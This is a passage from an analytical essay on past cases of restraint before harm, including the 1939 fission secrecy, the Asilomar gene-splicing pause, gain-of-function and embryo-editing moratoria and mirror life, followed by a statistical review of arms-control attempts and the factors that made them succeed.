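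That June, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before publication. Within weeks the committee fully controlled what American journals printed on fission, though no government had ordered this. The war had made physicists more willing to accept restrictions, and Breit's scheme needed only American journals to cooperate, whereas Szilard's had needed laboratories in four countries.

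The 1939 scheme broke down at stage 0. The later censorship held, but it was meant to keep knowledge from an enemy while work continued at home, so it resembles an export control more than a decision to give up the work. Several of the physicists who kept the secret later helped build the bomb.

### Why gene splicing alarmed its inventors

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, joins genetic material from different organisms. A researcher cuts two pieces of DNA at a particular sequence with one enzyme, which often leaves short matching ends that stick together, and seals the join with another. If one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, a bacterium can take up the combined ring and reproduce it each time it divides. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues used this method to combine genes for antibiotic resistance in the bacterium *E. coli*. They soon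 used it to put frog DNA into the bacterium as well.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes to people. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the final step. In 1973 scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy asked Berg to do so.

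In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and to stop joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria would copy. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before splicing in other animal DNA. Cohen and Boyer both signed. They also sought a patent on the technique that year, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes, so they had commercial as well as scientific reasons to want the work to continue. No breach of the pause is known, although nobody was policing it.

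### Asilomar and its scale of risks

The pause was meant to last until scientists could meet, which they did in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. According to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, some 150 people attended, mostly American scientists, along with officials, company representatives and 16 journalists. The companies included Merck and General Electric (Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). A few lawyers also attended and unsettled the scientists by explaining who could sue them after an accident. Hardly any ecologists attended, and environmental and other public interest groups had no real part in the decisions.

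The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, as Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* points out. Soviet biologists attended while their government was secretly expanding its weapons programme.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work should resume with safeguards. They admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They proposed matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk and revising both as evidence came in.

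| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, and no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets, and no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, and weakened bacteria |
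| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | None judged sufficient, so scientists should wait |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Researchers would breed strains that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that safety did not depend entirely on physical barriers and careful technicians. Berg and colleagues expected these strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They acknowledged that molecular biologists rarely studied how microbes survive in nature and would need help from people who did.

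In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited several kinds of experiment, including releasing spliced organisms into the environment. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the rules, and companies did so voluntarily. Some researchers broke the rules. In 1977 a group in San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified.

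Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Researchers also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary care.

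### Precaution, false alarm or self-protection?

Admirers regard Asilomar as a success because scientists spotted a possible danger, stopped, and worked out how to proceed before anyone was hurt. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* cites the writer Eva Amsen's view that the conference set a standard for how scientists can debate risk. Asilomar belongs at stage 1 on the scale of harm because spliced bacteria existed but had injured nobody.

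Others call it a false alarm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the pause had been a mistake. Since the rules were relaxed, laboratories have done vast numbers of routine splicing experiments with light precautions, and no epidemic has followed. This is better evidence than a clean safety record under strict rules, which might themselves have prevented accidents. It shows that the fears about ordinary experiments were exaggerated, but it reveals little about experiments on the deadliest pathogens, which stayed under tighter control. It also does not make the pause unreasonable, because Berg's group could not have known this in 1974 and waiting seven months did little harm.

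Sceptics with a more political view think the scientists were also protecting themselves from outsiders. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in its specific rules. Blue and Hogan (2024) object to experts writing the rules at an invitation-only meeting. They argue that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, repeated the problems of this model when it drew up principles for AI and then called for a pause.

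Events after the conference support part of this reading. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had examined them. The panel let the work go ahead in early 1977 with extra precautions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate gene splicing in 1977 and 1978, biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. But a wish to avoid legislation does not explain why the scientists publicised the danger when few people outside the field had heard of it.

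The motives probably coexisted. The scientists gave up little, which matters more when judging Asilomar as a precedent. Berg and colleagues asked people to give up a few months of work in a field they expected to "revolutionize" biology, then gave them a way to resume. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists had bacteria making human insulin. Asilomar is good evidence that competing researchers will keep to a brief pause with an end in sight, but not that they would abandon a promising field.

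### Bird flu: a pause that others later extended

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the methods, and an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details.

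On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They extended it and ended it after a year, once several governments had reviewed their rules. The signatories apparently observed the pause, but it covered only new experiments. Both original papers came out while it was in force, in May and June 2012, after the advisory board had changed its mind.

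In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and required extra review. After further suspensions in 2025, the White House issued a broader policy in July 2026. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that the policy applies to all pathogens, bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, and allows researchers who break the rules to be cut off for up to five years. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

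The policy has had a mixed reception, and even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will cause confusion (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The scientists' pause lasted a year because they chose when to end it. The government has kept experiments stopped for longer, but it may stop the wrong ones.

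### Cloned babies and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within days President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. American biologists' societies endorsed a voluntary five-year moratorium that autumn, and many countries passed laws against cloning people. A few people have since claimed to have cloned a baby, including a company linked to a UFO religion in 2002, but none has produced evidence.

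The restraint on human cloning has therefore held for almost thirty years, starting from stage 0. People have also given up very little by accepting it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals die young, so trying to clone people would probably have led to miscarriages and sick children. Few prospective parents needed a clone. Scientists wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, and many countries let them continue that work.

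Editing an embryo's genes is more tempting, because it might spare a child an inherited disease. By 2015 a tool called CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, had made editing cheap and fairly easy. That March, a group including Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, urged scientists not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. In October, a UNESCO panel of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and ministers called for a halt, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). In December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the method was safe and had broad public support.

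He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, went ahead anyway and announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had a safe way to prevent infection in such cases, and the edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A third child was born in 2019. Several American scientists had known of his plans and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

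He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and willing couples, so a norm that nearly every expert accepted could not stop him. The norm did make his announcement a scandal instead of a triumph, and no birth from an edited embryo has been confirmed since. About 70 countries prohibit the practice. But in 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing, while professional societies for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

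| Restraint | Stage when it began | Duration | Breadth | Who defected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | 0 | About three weeks | Key laboratories in the United States, with British and Danish support | The French team refused to join | Broke down |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | 1 | Seven months, then containment rules | Certain experiments, in all countries | Nobody known during the pause | Held |
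| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 1 | One year | 39 leading researchers | Nobody known | Held |
| Human cloning, 1997 | 0 | Almost 30 years so far | Births, but often not research embryos | Several claims, none verified | Held |
| Edited embryos for pregnancy, 2015 | 0 | 11 years so far | Nearly all researchers in the field | He Jiankui, 2018 | Held with serious violations |

A single defector ended Szilard's scheme. The norm on embryo editing survived a defector because the three resulting births did not make further births harder to prevent. The rate of compliance needed therefore depends on the technology.

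### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Nature uses only one form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some of these molecules. The body breaks these versions down slowly, so they may allow longer-lasting drugs.

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and might not respond properly to reversed ones. Antibiotics might also fail, as might the viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria. The bacterium could then spread through people, livestock, crops and wild ecosystems at once, and nobody would be able to remove it. Nobody has tested this, so the concern rests on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria.

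Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that a warning about mirror organisms appeared as early as 1992. The warning had little effect, and the European Union, the United States and China all later funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria (The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024)). Some of the work's current opponents had once pursued it, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project to build a mirror cell.

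Others quickly agreed with the scientists. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the scientists' analysis and supported its main findings. Hundreds of scientists, ethicists and officials agreed at meetings at Asilomar and in Paris that safeguards were needed. Neither Cuéllar and colleagues nor Ireland knew of anyone still trying to make a mirror organism.

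Institutions had done less by late 2026, although more than they usually do for something that does not exist:

- In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree red lines well before the technology is feasible.
- In July the new American policy on pathogens barred federal funding for mirror life research. Huxiu noted that no government had yet outlawed the work.
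- The same month, researchers at the think tank RAND set out a plan to prevent mirror life anywhere, which would involve America's competitors as well as its allies (*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*).

Nobody has built even an ordinary cell from scratch, and Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might bring it sooner. The expense aids restraint by limiting the number of groups that could defect. If five groups could create mirror life, and each had a 1% chance of trying and succeeding, there would be a 95% chance that none did. With 50 groups, that chance would fall to about 61%. The UN board expects progress in mirror biology to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might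 try.

Mirror life is a current test of restraint at stage 0, and in one respect it is easy because there is little to give up. Cuéllar and colleagues see little benefit in mirror bacteria, since the most plausible use is to manufacture mirror molecules that chemists can already make in other ways. Scientists who renounce mirror bacteria can keep nearly everything else they want from the field. Unlike nuclear weapons in 1945, mirror bacteria have not yet given any state an advantage to protect.

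The choice is harder for research that stops just short of creating a living cell. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, could make long mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can, which drug developers would welcome. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Scientists met in Manchester in September 2025 to discuss where to draw the line, and a month later Cuéllar and colleagues wrote that this was still unclear. They also warned that some researchers may defend their own work even if it makes mirror bacteria easier to create. The American funding ban doesn't cover privately financed laboratories, and extending the rules to them would take an act of Congress.

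## How often restraint came before harm

Estimating how often restraint came before harm requires a list compiled for another purpose, because episodes picked for their interest may not be representative. The most useful list is an appendix in which Scharre and Lamberth grade 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient India to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Of the 37 attempts since 1868, 15 came before harm, and 10 of those 15 succeeded by Scharre and Lamberth's standards. Stricter counting lowers the success rate from two-thirds to about half. Both rates cover only attempts, and for most military technologies no government attempted arms control before harm occurred.

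### What the list contains

The appendix covers treaties, informal export controls and a few cases in which rivals held back without any agreement. It omits terms that victors imposed on a defeated country. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as successful if it restrained which weapons states developed, how many they produced, where they deployed them or how they used them. They treat success as a matter of degree, so the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons qualify despite violations by Syria and the Soviet Union. An agreement that required little of states can get the same rating as one that required a lot.

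Seven entries predate 1868 and are of little use for estimating a rate. Three are ancient Indian rules, and nobody knows whether armies obeyed them. The other four include two famous cases with opposite outcomes. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but armies were using it widely by the end of the twelfth century. Japan largely gave up guns for 250 years, although its rulers never outlawed them. They gathered the gunsmiths in one city and paid them salaries whether or not they made guns.

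Scharre and Lamberth did not record how much harm each weapon had done before the attempt to limit it. The stages in the table below are therefore a new coding, which they might dispute in places. Three rules settle most cases:

- An entry that covers several agreements takes the stage of the earliest one.
- Limits on the number or spread of nuclear weapons take stage 3, because those weapons had already destroyed two cities.
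- The rules on submarine attacks date from 1930, although the appendix also lists a 1907 agreement, because that agreement did not mention submarines.

The columns follow Scharre and Lamberth's own verdicts, and "successful" includes entries that they call generally or partly successful.

| Stage | Successful | Successful, then collapsed | Failed, short-lived or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1967; weapons on the moon, 1967; nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971; fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 1980 | None | Gas shells, 1899 |
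| 1 | Exploding bullets, 1868; weapons in Antarctica, 1959; nuclear-free zones, from 1967; anti-satellite weapons, 1970s and 1980s; neutron bombs, 1970s; blinding lasers, 1995 | Missile defences, 1972 | Bombs from balloons, 1899; proposed submarine ban, 1899; bombing of undefended towns, 1907 |
| 2 | Expanding bullets, 1899; sawback bayonets, First World War; nuclear tests, from 1963; environmental weapons, 1976 | None | None |
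| 3 | Poison, 1899; needlessly cruel weapons, 1899; use of gas and germs, 1925; spread of nuclear weapons, 1968; biological weapons, 1972; numbers of long-range nuclear weapons, from 1972; exports for chemical and biological weapons, 1985; missile exports, 1987; chemical weapons, 1993; conventional arms exports, 1996; landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 | Intermediate-range missiles, 1987; conventional forces in Europe, 1990 | Size of navies, 1922; submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930; rules on landmines, 1980; incendiary weapons, 1980 |

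The entry on fragments covers weapons that would leave glass or plastic shards in the body where a surgeon could not find them. No army is known to have built its forces around such a weapon. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could deploy against each other's missiles. It ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew.

Early attempts succeeded about as often as late ones. The rate was 67% (10 of 15) at stages 0 and 1 and 73% (16 of 22) at stages 2 and 3, a difference that is not meaningful with so few cases. Waiting for a disaster did not obviously make agreements more durable, although it may have made governments more willing to negotiate them.

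### Checking the doubtful entries

Seven of the 15 early entries need a second look, and three entries from the later stages arguably belong among them.

Scharre and Lamberth call the restraint on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s successful but currently threatened. China ended the pause in destructive tests in 2007, so *lapsed* is the better grade. Vaynman and Volpe recorded no agreement, because the superpowers' talks failed. The verdicts differ because Scharre and Lamberth assessed how states behaved, while Vaynman and Volpe looked for signed agreements.

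**The proposed submarine ban.** This entry combines the vote of 1899 with the failed treaty of 1922, when submarines had already killed thousands of people. Even the 1899 proposal did not clearly come before harm, since a Confederate submarine had sunk a warship in the American Civil War and killed five of its crew. One could drop the entry for that reason, but not because nobody agreed to the ban, since a count of attempts has to include those that failed.

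The superpowers had deployed nuclear missiles but never fired one in war when they first limited long-range missiles in 1972 and when they reached an agreement on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Both agreements, which have since lapsed, would be at stage 1 if one grades the missile and not its warhead.

**Environmental weapons.** This treaty is classified as stage 2 because the United States had already used cloud seeding in Vietnam. If the treaty is read narrowly, as covering only much more powerful techniques, it is classified as stage 0 and counts as an additional success.

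Five of the ten successes are promises to keep weapons out of particular places: Antarctica, orbit, the moon, the seabed and the nuclear-free zones. The rules for orbit and the moon come from the same treaty. Counted separately, these easy promises make up half of the successes, so it makes sense to merge them. Orbit has the strongest case for a separate entry because weapons there had some military appeal. Keeping it separate would give 7 successes in 12 cases, or 58%.

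| Change to the first count | Held | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Merge the five promises about places | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Grade anti-satellite restraint as lapsed | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Add both missile agreements, as lapsed | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| Drop the proposed submarine ban | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Add environmental weapons | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Make every change that lowers the rate | 5 of 13 | 38% |
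| Make every change that raises it | 11 of 15 | 73% |

There is a strong case for merging the promises about places and regrading anti-satellite weapons. The other changes are arguable either way. With only the first two changes, restraint came before harm in 5 of 11 cases, or 45%.

The laser ban keeps its grade even though the US Defense Department accused Chinese personnel in 2018 of injuring American pilots near Djibouti with lasers. Vaynman and Volpe describe the devices as dazzlers, which the ban permits. But if Russia put a nuclear weapon in orbit and the ban on orbital weapons broke down, the merged entry would no longer be a clean success. Counting it as a failure would change the result to 4 of 11.

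The success rate also depends on how long restraint has to last. The limits on missile defences lasted 30 years, and no country destroyed a satellite in a test for more than two decades after 1985. If a few decades are enough, both cases count as successes, and the rate rises from 5 of 11 to 7 of 11, or 64%.

### Two periods with different results

States made five of the early attempts on this list before 1914, and only the ban on exploding bullets held. They made the other six after 1945, counting the promises about places as one, and four of those held. The success rates are 20% and 67%, so the overall rate of 45% describes neither period well.

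Later bans may have held more often because diplomats learned to write better agreements. Governments may also have learned to choose easier ones, since the later bans tend to cover weapons they could do without. But the Hague bans were followed within 15 years by a world war between the great powers, and no such war has happened since 1945. The later bans have survived several serious crises and many smaller wars, but nobody knows how many would survive a long war between major powers. Anyone who applies their higher success rate to a new technology is assuming that such a war will not happen, or that it would not affect the result.

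### Adding scientists, ozone and germs

The appendix covers only weapons, so it omits the scientific pauses and the ozone agreements. Adding them requires deciding how strict to be about timing. If only stages 0 and 1 count, the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention are excluded, but an earlier, weaker measure qualifies in each case: the 1978 American ban on CFC aerosol sprays, and the 1925 ban on germ warfare if one disregards the deliberate infection of mules during the First World War.

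The count starts at 5 of 11. The five scientific cases add three restraints that held (gene splicing, bird flu and human cloning), one that held with serious violations (embryo editing) and one that broke down (fission research). The aerosol ban also held. The ban on germ weapons held with serious violations, the worst being Japan's attacks on China.

Loose timing also counts restraint at stage 2. The count then includes the Montreal Protocol instead of the aerosol ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention instead of the germ ban, although the Convention reaches stage 2 only on the lowest estimates of how many people Japan's germ warfare killed. It also includes the four stage 2 entries in the appendix.

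| Timing | Cases | Held | Held, including serious violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (stages 0 and 1) | 18 | 9 (50%) | 11 (61%) |
| Loose (stages 0 to 2) | 22 | 13 (59%) | 15 (68%) |

The strict figure counts a seven-month pause in gene splicing the same as six decades without nuclear weapons in orbit. Removing the two short pauses, on gene splicing and bird flu, lowers the figure to 7 of 16, or 44%.

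The loose figure probably makes the record of restraint look better than it is. All four of the appendix's stage 2 entries held, but stage 2 contains only cases in which governments responded quickly to limited harm. These entries therefore don't show that a little harm is an ideal warning. When governments ignore limited harm, it often grows, and any later agreement enters the list at stage 3, while cases in which they never act aren't listed at all.

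### How far to trust a rate of one half

Eighteen cases is a small sample. If they were independent draws from the same process, a standard 95% confidence interval around 9 of 18 would run from 29% to 71%.

The cases are not independent. Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as path-dependent, meaning one agreement makes similar ones easier. The bans on chemical and biological weapons built on ancient rules against poison, and the ban on expanding bullets built on the earlier ban on exploding bullets. The landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible. They also think the Cold War agreements led to more agreements. Failures come in groups too. All four early failures in the appendix began at the two Hague conferences, and the First World War exposed most of them at once.

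Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *n* cases fall into groups of average size *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the cases carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Nobody has measured *ρ* for arms control. With groups of five and a modest *ρ* of 0.25, the 18 cases are worth only nine, and the interval widens to between 23% and 77%. Even this range allows only for chance. It leaves out disputes over grading and any cases that are missing from the list.

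The evidence therefore rules out little except the claims that early restraint never holds and that it nearly always does.

### What the list leaves out

Some attempts at restraint failed without producing an agreement that the appendix could list. In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed limiting missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States wanted to ban testing and deployment, with inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests. Neither accepted the other's terms, and the United States began deploying the missiles that June. The appendix has no entry for this attempt, although it came before the missiles had hurt anyone.

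There are probably many more forgotten failures. Scharre and Lamberth count 17 separate years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading powers met to discuss arms control, but their appendix has only 12 entries for the period from 1868 to the Second World War. It omits the 1923 draft rules for air warfare, which no government adopted. That draft came too late to affect the early cases, but it shows how easily a failure can be left out of such a list. Adding five forgotten failures at stages 0 and 1 would lower the strict rate from 50% to 39% (9 of 23), and adding ten would lower it to 32%.

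Including other omitted cases would raise the rate. In 1989 the superpowers agreed not to use lasers in peacetime in ways that could injure each other's troops, six years before the ban on blinding lasers. Vaynman and Volpe include that agreement, but Scharre and Lamberth's appendix does not. Restraint within a single government is even harder to find. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments abandoned because of both risk and cost. Adding five omitted successes would raise the strict rate to 61% (14 of 23).

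These two kinds of omission may not cancel out. Failed diplomacy usually leaves letters, drafts and memoirs, so historians could find much of it, while a weapon that an official quietly dropped may leave no record. But a missing weapon is also easier to mistake for restraint, because most ideas for weapons are abandoned for ordinary reasons such as cost.

For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers brainstorm, ask colleagues and read related work, then pick a promising example to study. This can show what kinds of pressure can stop a technology, but not how often such pressure works, because the search covers only successes.

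### Attempts or technologies

A diplomat about to propose a treaty might reasonably start from the success rate per attempt, which is about one half. A forecast for a new and dangerous technology must also account for the possibility that governments never attempt a treaty. The chance that an agreement restrains the technology early is the chance that governments try in time, multiplied by the chance that the attempt holds.

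Estimating the first of those chances requires a list of technologies rather than agreements. The 24 military technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied are such a list, because they are meant to cover everything that states have used as a distinct weapon, or as a vehicle for one, since the industrial revolution. States reached at least one voluntary agreement in 19 of the study's 29 cases and none in seven. In the other three, the only limits were terms that victors imposed on the losers of a war.

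An agreement can involve very little, so the figure of 19 out of 29 (66%) is less encouraging than it looks. The agreements on warships include a United Nations register to which governments voluntarily report their arms transfers. Machine guns also count as limited, although no major army has given them up. Vaynman and Volpe wanted to know how technology shapes verification, and weak agreements are much more informative about that than about restraint.

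Nor did Vaynman and Volpe record whether agreement came before harm, so this too needs a new coding. Governments tried to limit at most seven of the 24 technologies before the technology had hurt anyone in war: poison gas, airships, aeroplanes, submarines, biological weapons, space weapons and lasers. The limits on space weapons and lasers held, though each covered only part of the technology. The calculation is

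7/24 × 2/7 = 2/24, or about 8%.

For the other 17, governments acted after people had died or did not act at all. Armies used machine guns, tanks and torpedoes long before anyone negotiated limits on them. As of 2021, Vaynman and Volpe found no effort by governments to limit hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight, although several private organisations had studied the idea. Coe and Vaynman don't give a rate of early restraint, but the low rate found here fits their view that states mostly arm "largely free of agreed constraints".

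Only two of the seven attempts held, compared with about half in the earlier count, partly because the two counts group weapons differently. Scharre and Lamberth list weapons in orbit, weapons on the moon and anti-satellite weapons separately, whereas Vaynman and Volpe treat space as one technology. The count of seven also excludes narrow promises about nuclear weapons, such as keeping them off the seabed, because nuclear weapons had already killed people before those promises were made.

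The 8% figure depends on what counts as a dangerous technology. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components, support equipment and means of production. They name 12 examples, including electricity, railways, semiconductors and high-performance computers, and know of no international agreement to limit any of them. Adding the 12 would lower the rate to 2 of 36, or 6%. Vaynman and Volpe have good reason to leave them out, because states would gain little from giving them up together. The figure also excludes civilian technologies, some of which would count against early restraint. For example, governments restricted asbestos and leaded petrol only after decades of harm.

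Another of Vaynman and Volpe's rules lowers the figure. They list a weapon only if it has been in operational use, so the count leaves out the most complete kind of restraint, in which nobody ever deploys the weapon. They exclude high-energy laser weapons, for instance, because these had not got past the experimental stage. Engineering problems probably explain why the lasers had got no further, but the same rule would exclude a weapon that governments had deliberately given up before deploying it.

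Suppose that history contains *k* such hidden cases, each a dangerous weapon that someone could have built and chose not to. The rate per technology becomes

(2 + *k*) / (24 + *k*).

Five hidden cases would raise the estimate from 8% to 24%, and twenty would raise it to 50%. Maas's 160 or so candidates may include some of them. Checking which candidates were dangerous, feasible and deliberately given up would narrow the estimate more than further argument over how to grade famous treaties.

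## What the successes had in common

Scholars who have compared past attempts to limit weapons mostly agree that some succeeded mainly because governments could manage without the weapons they gave up. The eleven attempts to restrain a weapon before it caused harm fit this view. Three concerned weapons that a major power valued highly, and none of those restraints has lasted, while five of the other eight have. But three cases are very few, and two of those three restraints did last for decades. It is also hard to judge how much governments wanted a weapon without being swayed by what they later did with it.

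### Three accounts of why restraint works

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) looks for traits that make a weapon easy or hard to regulate. Watts thinks effectiveness probably matters most, and he divides it into access, the ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot, and dominance, the ability to win a battle or a war. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons provide access. They cause terrible suffering, but they reach soldiers inside bunkers, so governments have restricted their use near civilians without banning their use against troops. His main example of dominance is nuclear weapons.

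His other five criteria are less decisive:

- Novelty has worked both ways. Governments accepted early limits on gas and bombing from balloons but refused them for submarines.
- Wide deployment makes a ban harder, though campaigners against landmines eventually overcame it.
- Medical compatibility means that army surgeons can treat the wounds by their usual methods. Weapons that defeat those methods, such as fragments that X-rays miss, are easier to ban.
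- Disruptiveness is a bad sign for regulation. Established powers often try to ban weapons that threaten their position, as the popes did with the crossbow, and they nearly always fail.
- Notoriety helps, whether public disgust arises by itself or campaigners cultivate it.

Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholar who doubts that the laser ban is a useful precedent, considers only bans and lists eight factors that affect whether they succeed. Four concern the weapon: whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether it strikes indiscriminately, how well it works, and whether something else can do the same job. The other four are a clear and narrow rule, earlier rules on similar weapons, public concern, and commitment from enough states, including those that make the weapon. Crootof gives the argument about suffering little weight by itself, because campaigners have made it about nearly every weapon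 they wanted to ban.

Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists and group the factors into desirability and feasibility. The desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror, which can include the danger that it will start a war in a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether each side can check that the other is complying, and how few states need to agree. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high.

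All three accounts put military value first. They differ more about the treaty itself. Watts's criteria describe weapons, so they leave out how the rule is worded and how compliance is checked, which are central for Scharre and Lamberth. Crootof sees wide participation as an advantage because each government that joins may encourage others, whereas Scharre and Lamberth prefer agreements that need few participants. These views are compatible if a treaty needs only the few states able to build the weapon but is open to all others.

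The accounts conflict more directly over disruptive weapons. Watts finds that efforts to ban them rarely work, but Scharre and Lamberth list several treaties on destabilising weapons that succeeded for at least a time, including the one on missile defences. They disagree partly because "disruptive" and "destabilising" can describe different threats. The crossbow threatened the rank of armoured knights, who had no reason to offer crossbowmen anything for giving it up, while missile defences threatened a balance that both superpowers wanted to keep.

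It is hard to predict from a technology's novelty whether governments will restrict it, because uncertainty about its usefulness could plausibly make them more or less willing to do so. In 1899, governments accepted limits on gas shells and balloons partly because they did not know how useful these would be. But in *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to weapons that choose their own targets and concluded that uncertainty about their effectiveness made regulation less likely.

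Scharre and Lamberth advise diplomats who want to ban a new weapon to define it by its intended effect, because technical details will change. The laser ban did this and has held. The 1899 declaration on gas shells also did this, but it broke down. Such a definition keeps a ban from going out of date, but it does not stop a government that wants the weapon.

### Checking the factors against the early cases

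The table below covers the eleven early attempts left after merging the promises to keep weapons out of particular places. The codings are new and describe the situation when governments agreed or voted. Military value is high if a major power had or was building the weapon and expected it to add something important to what it could already do. "Few" means about five states or fewer could have built the weapon.

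| Restraint | Military value at the time | Another way to do the job? | Simple rule? | Capable states | Cheating easy to see? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Low | Yes | Yes | Many | Yes | Held |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unproven | Yes | No | Many | Yes | Broke down |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Unproven | No | Yes | Many | Yes | Lapsed |
| Proposed submarine ban, 1899 | High | No | Yes | Many | Yes | Never agreed |
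| Bombing of undefended towns, 1907 | Unproven | No | No | Many | Yes | Broke down |
| Weapons in particular places, from 1959 | Low | Yes | Yes | Few | Mostly | Held |
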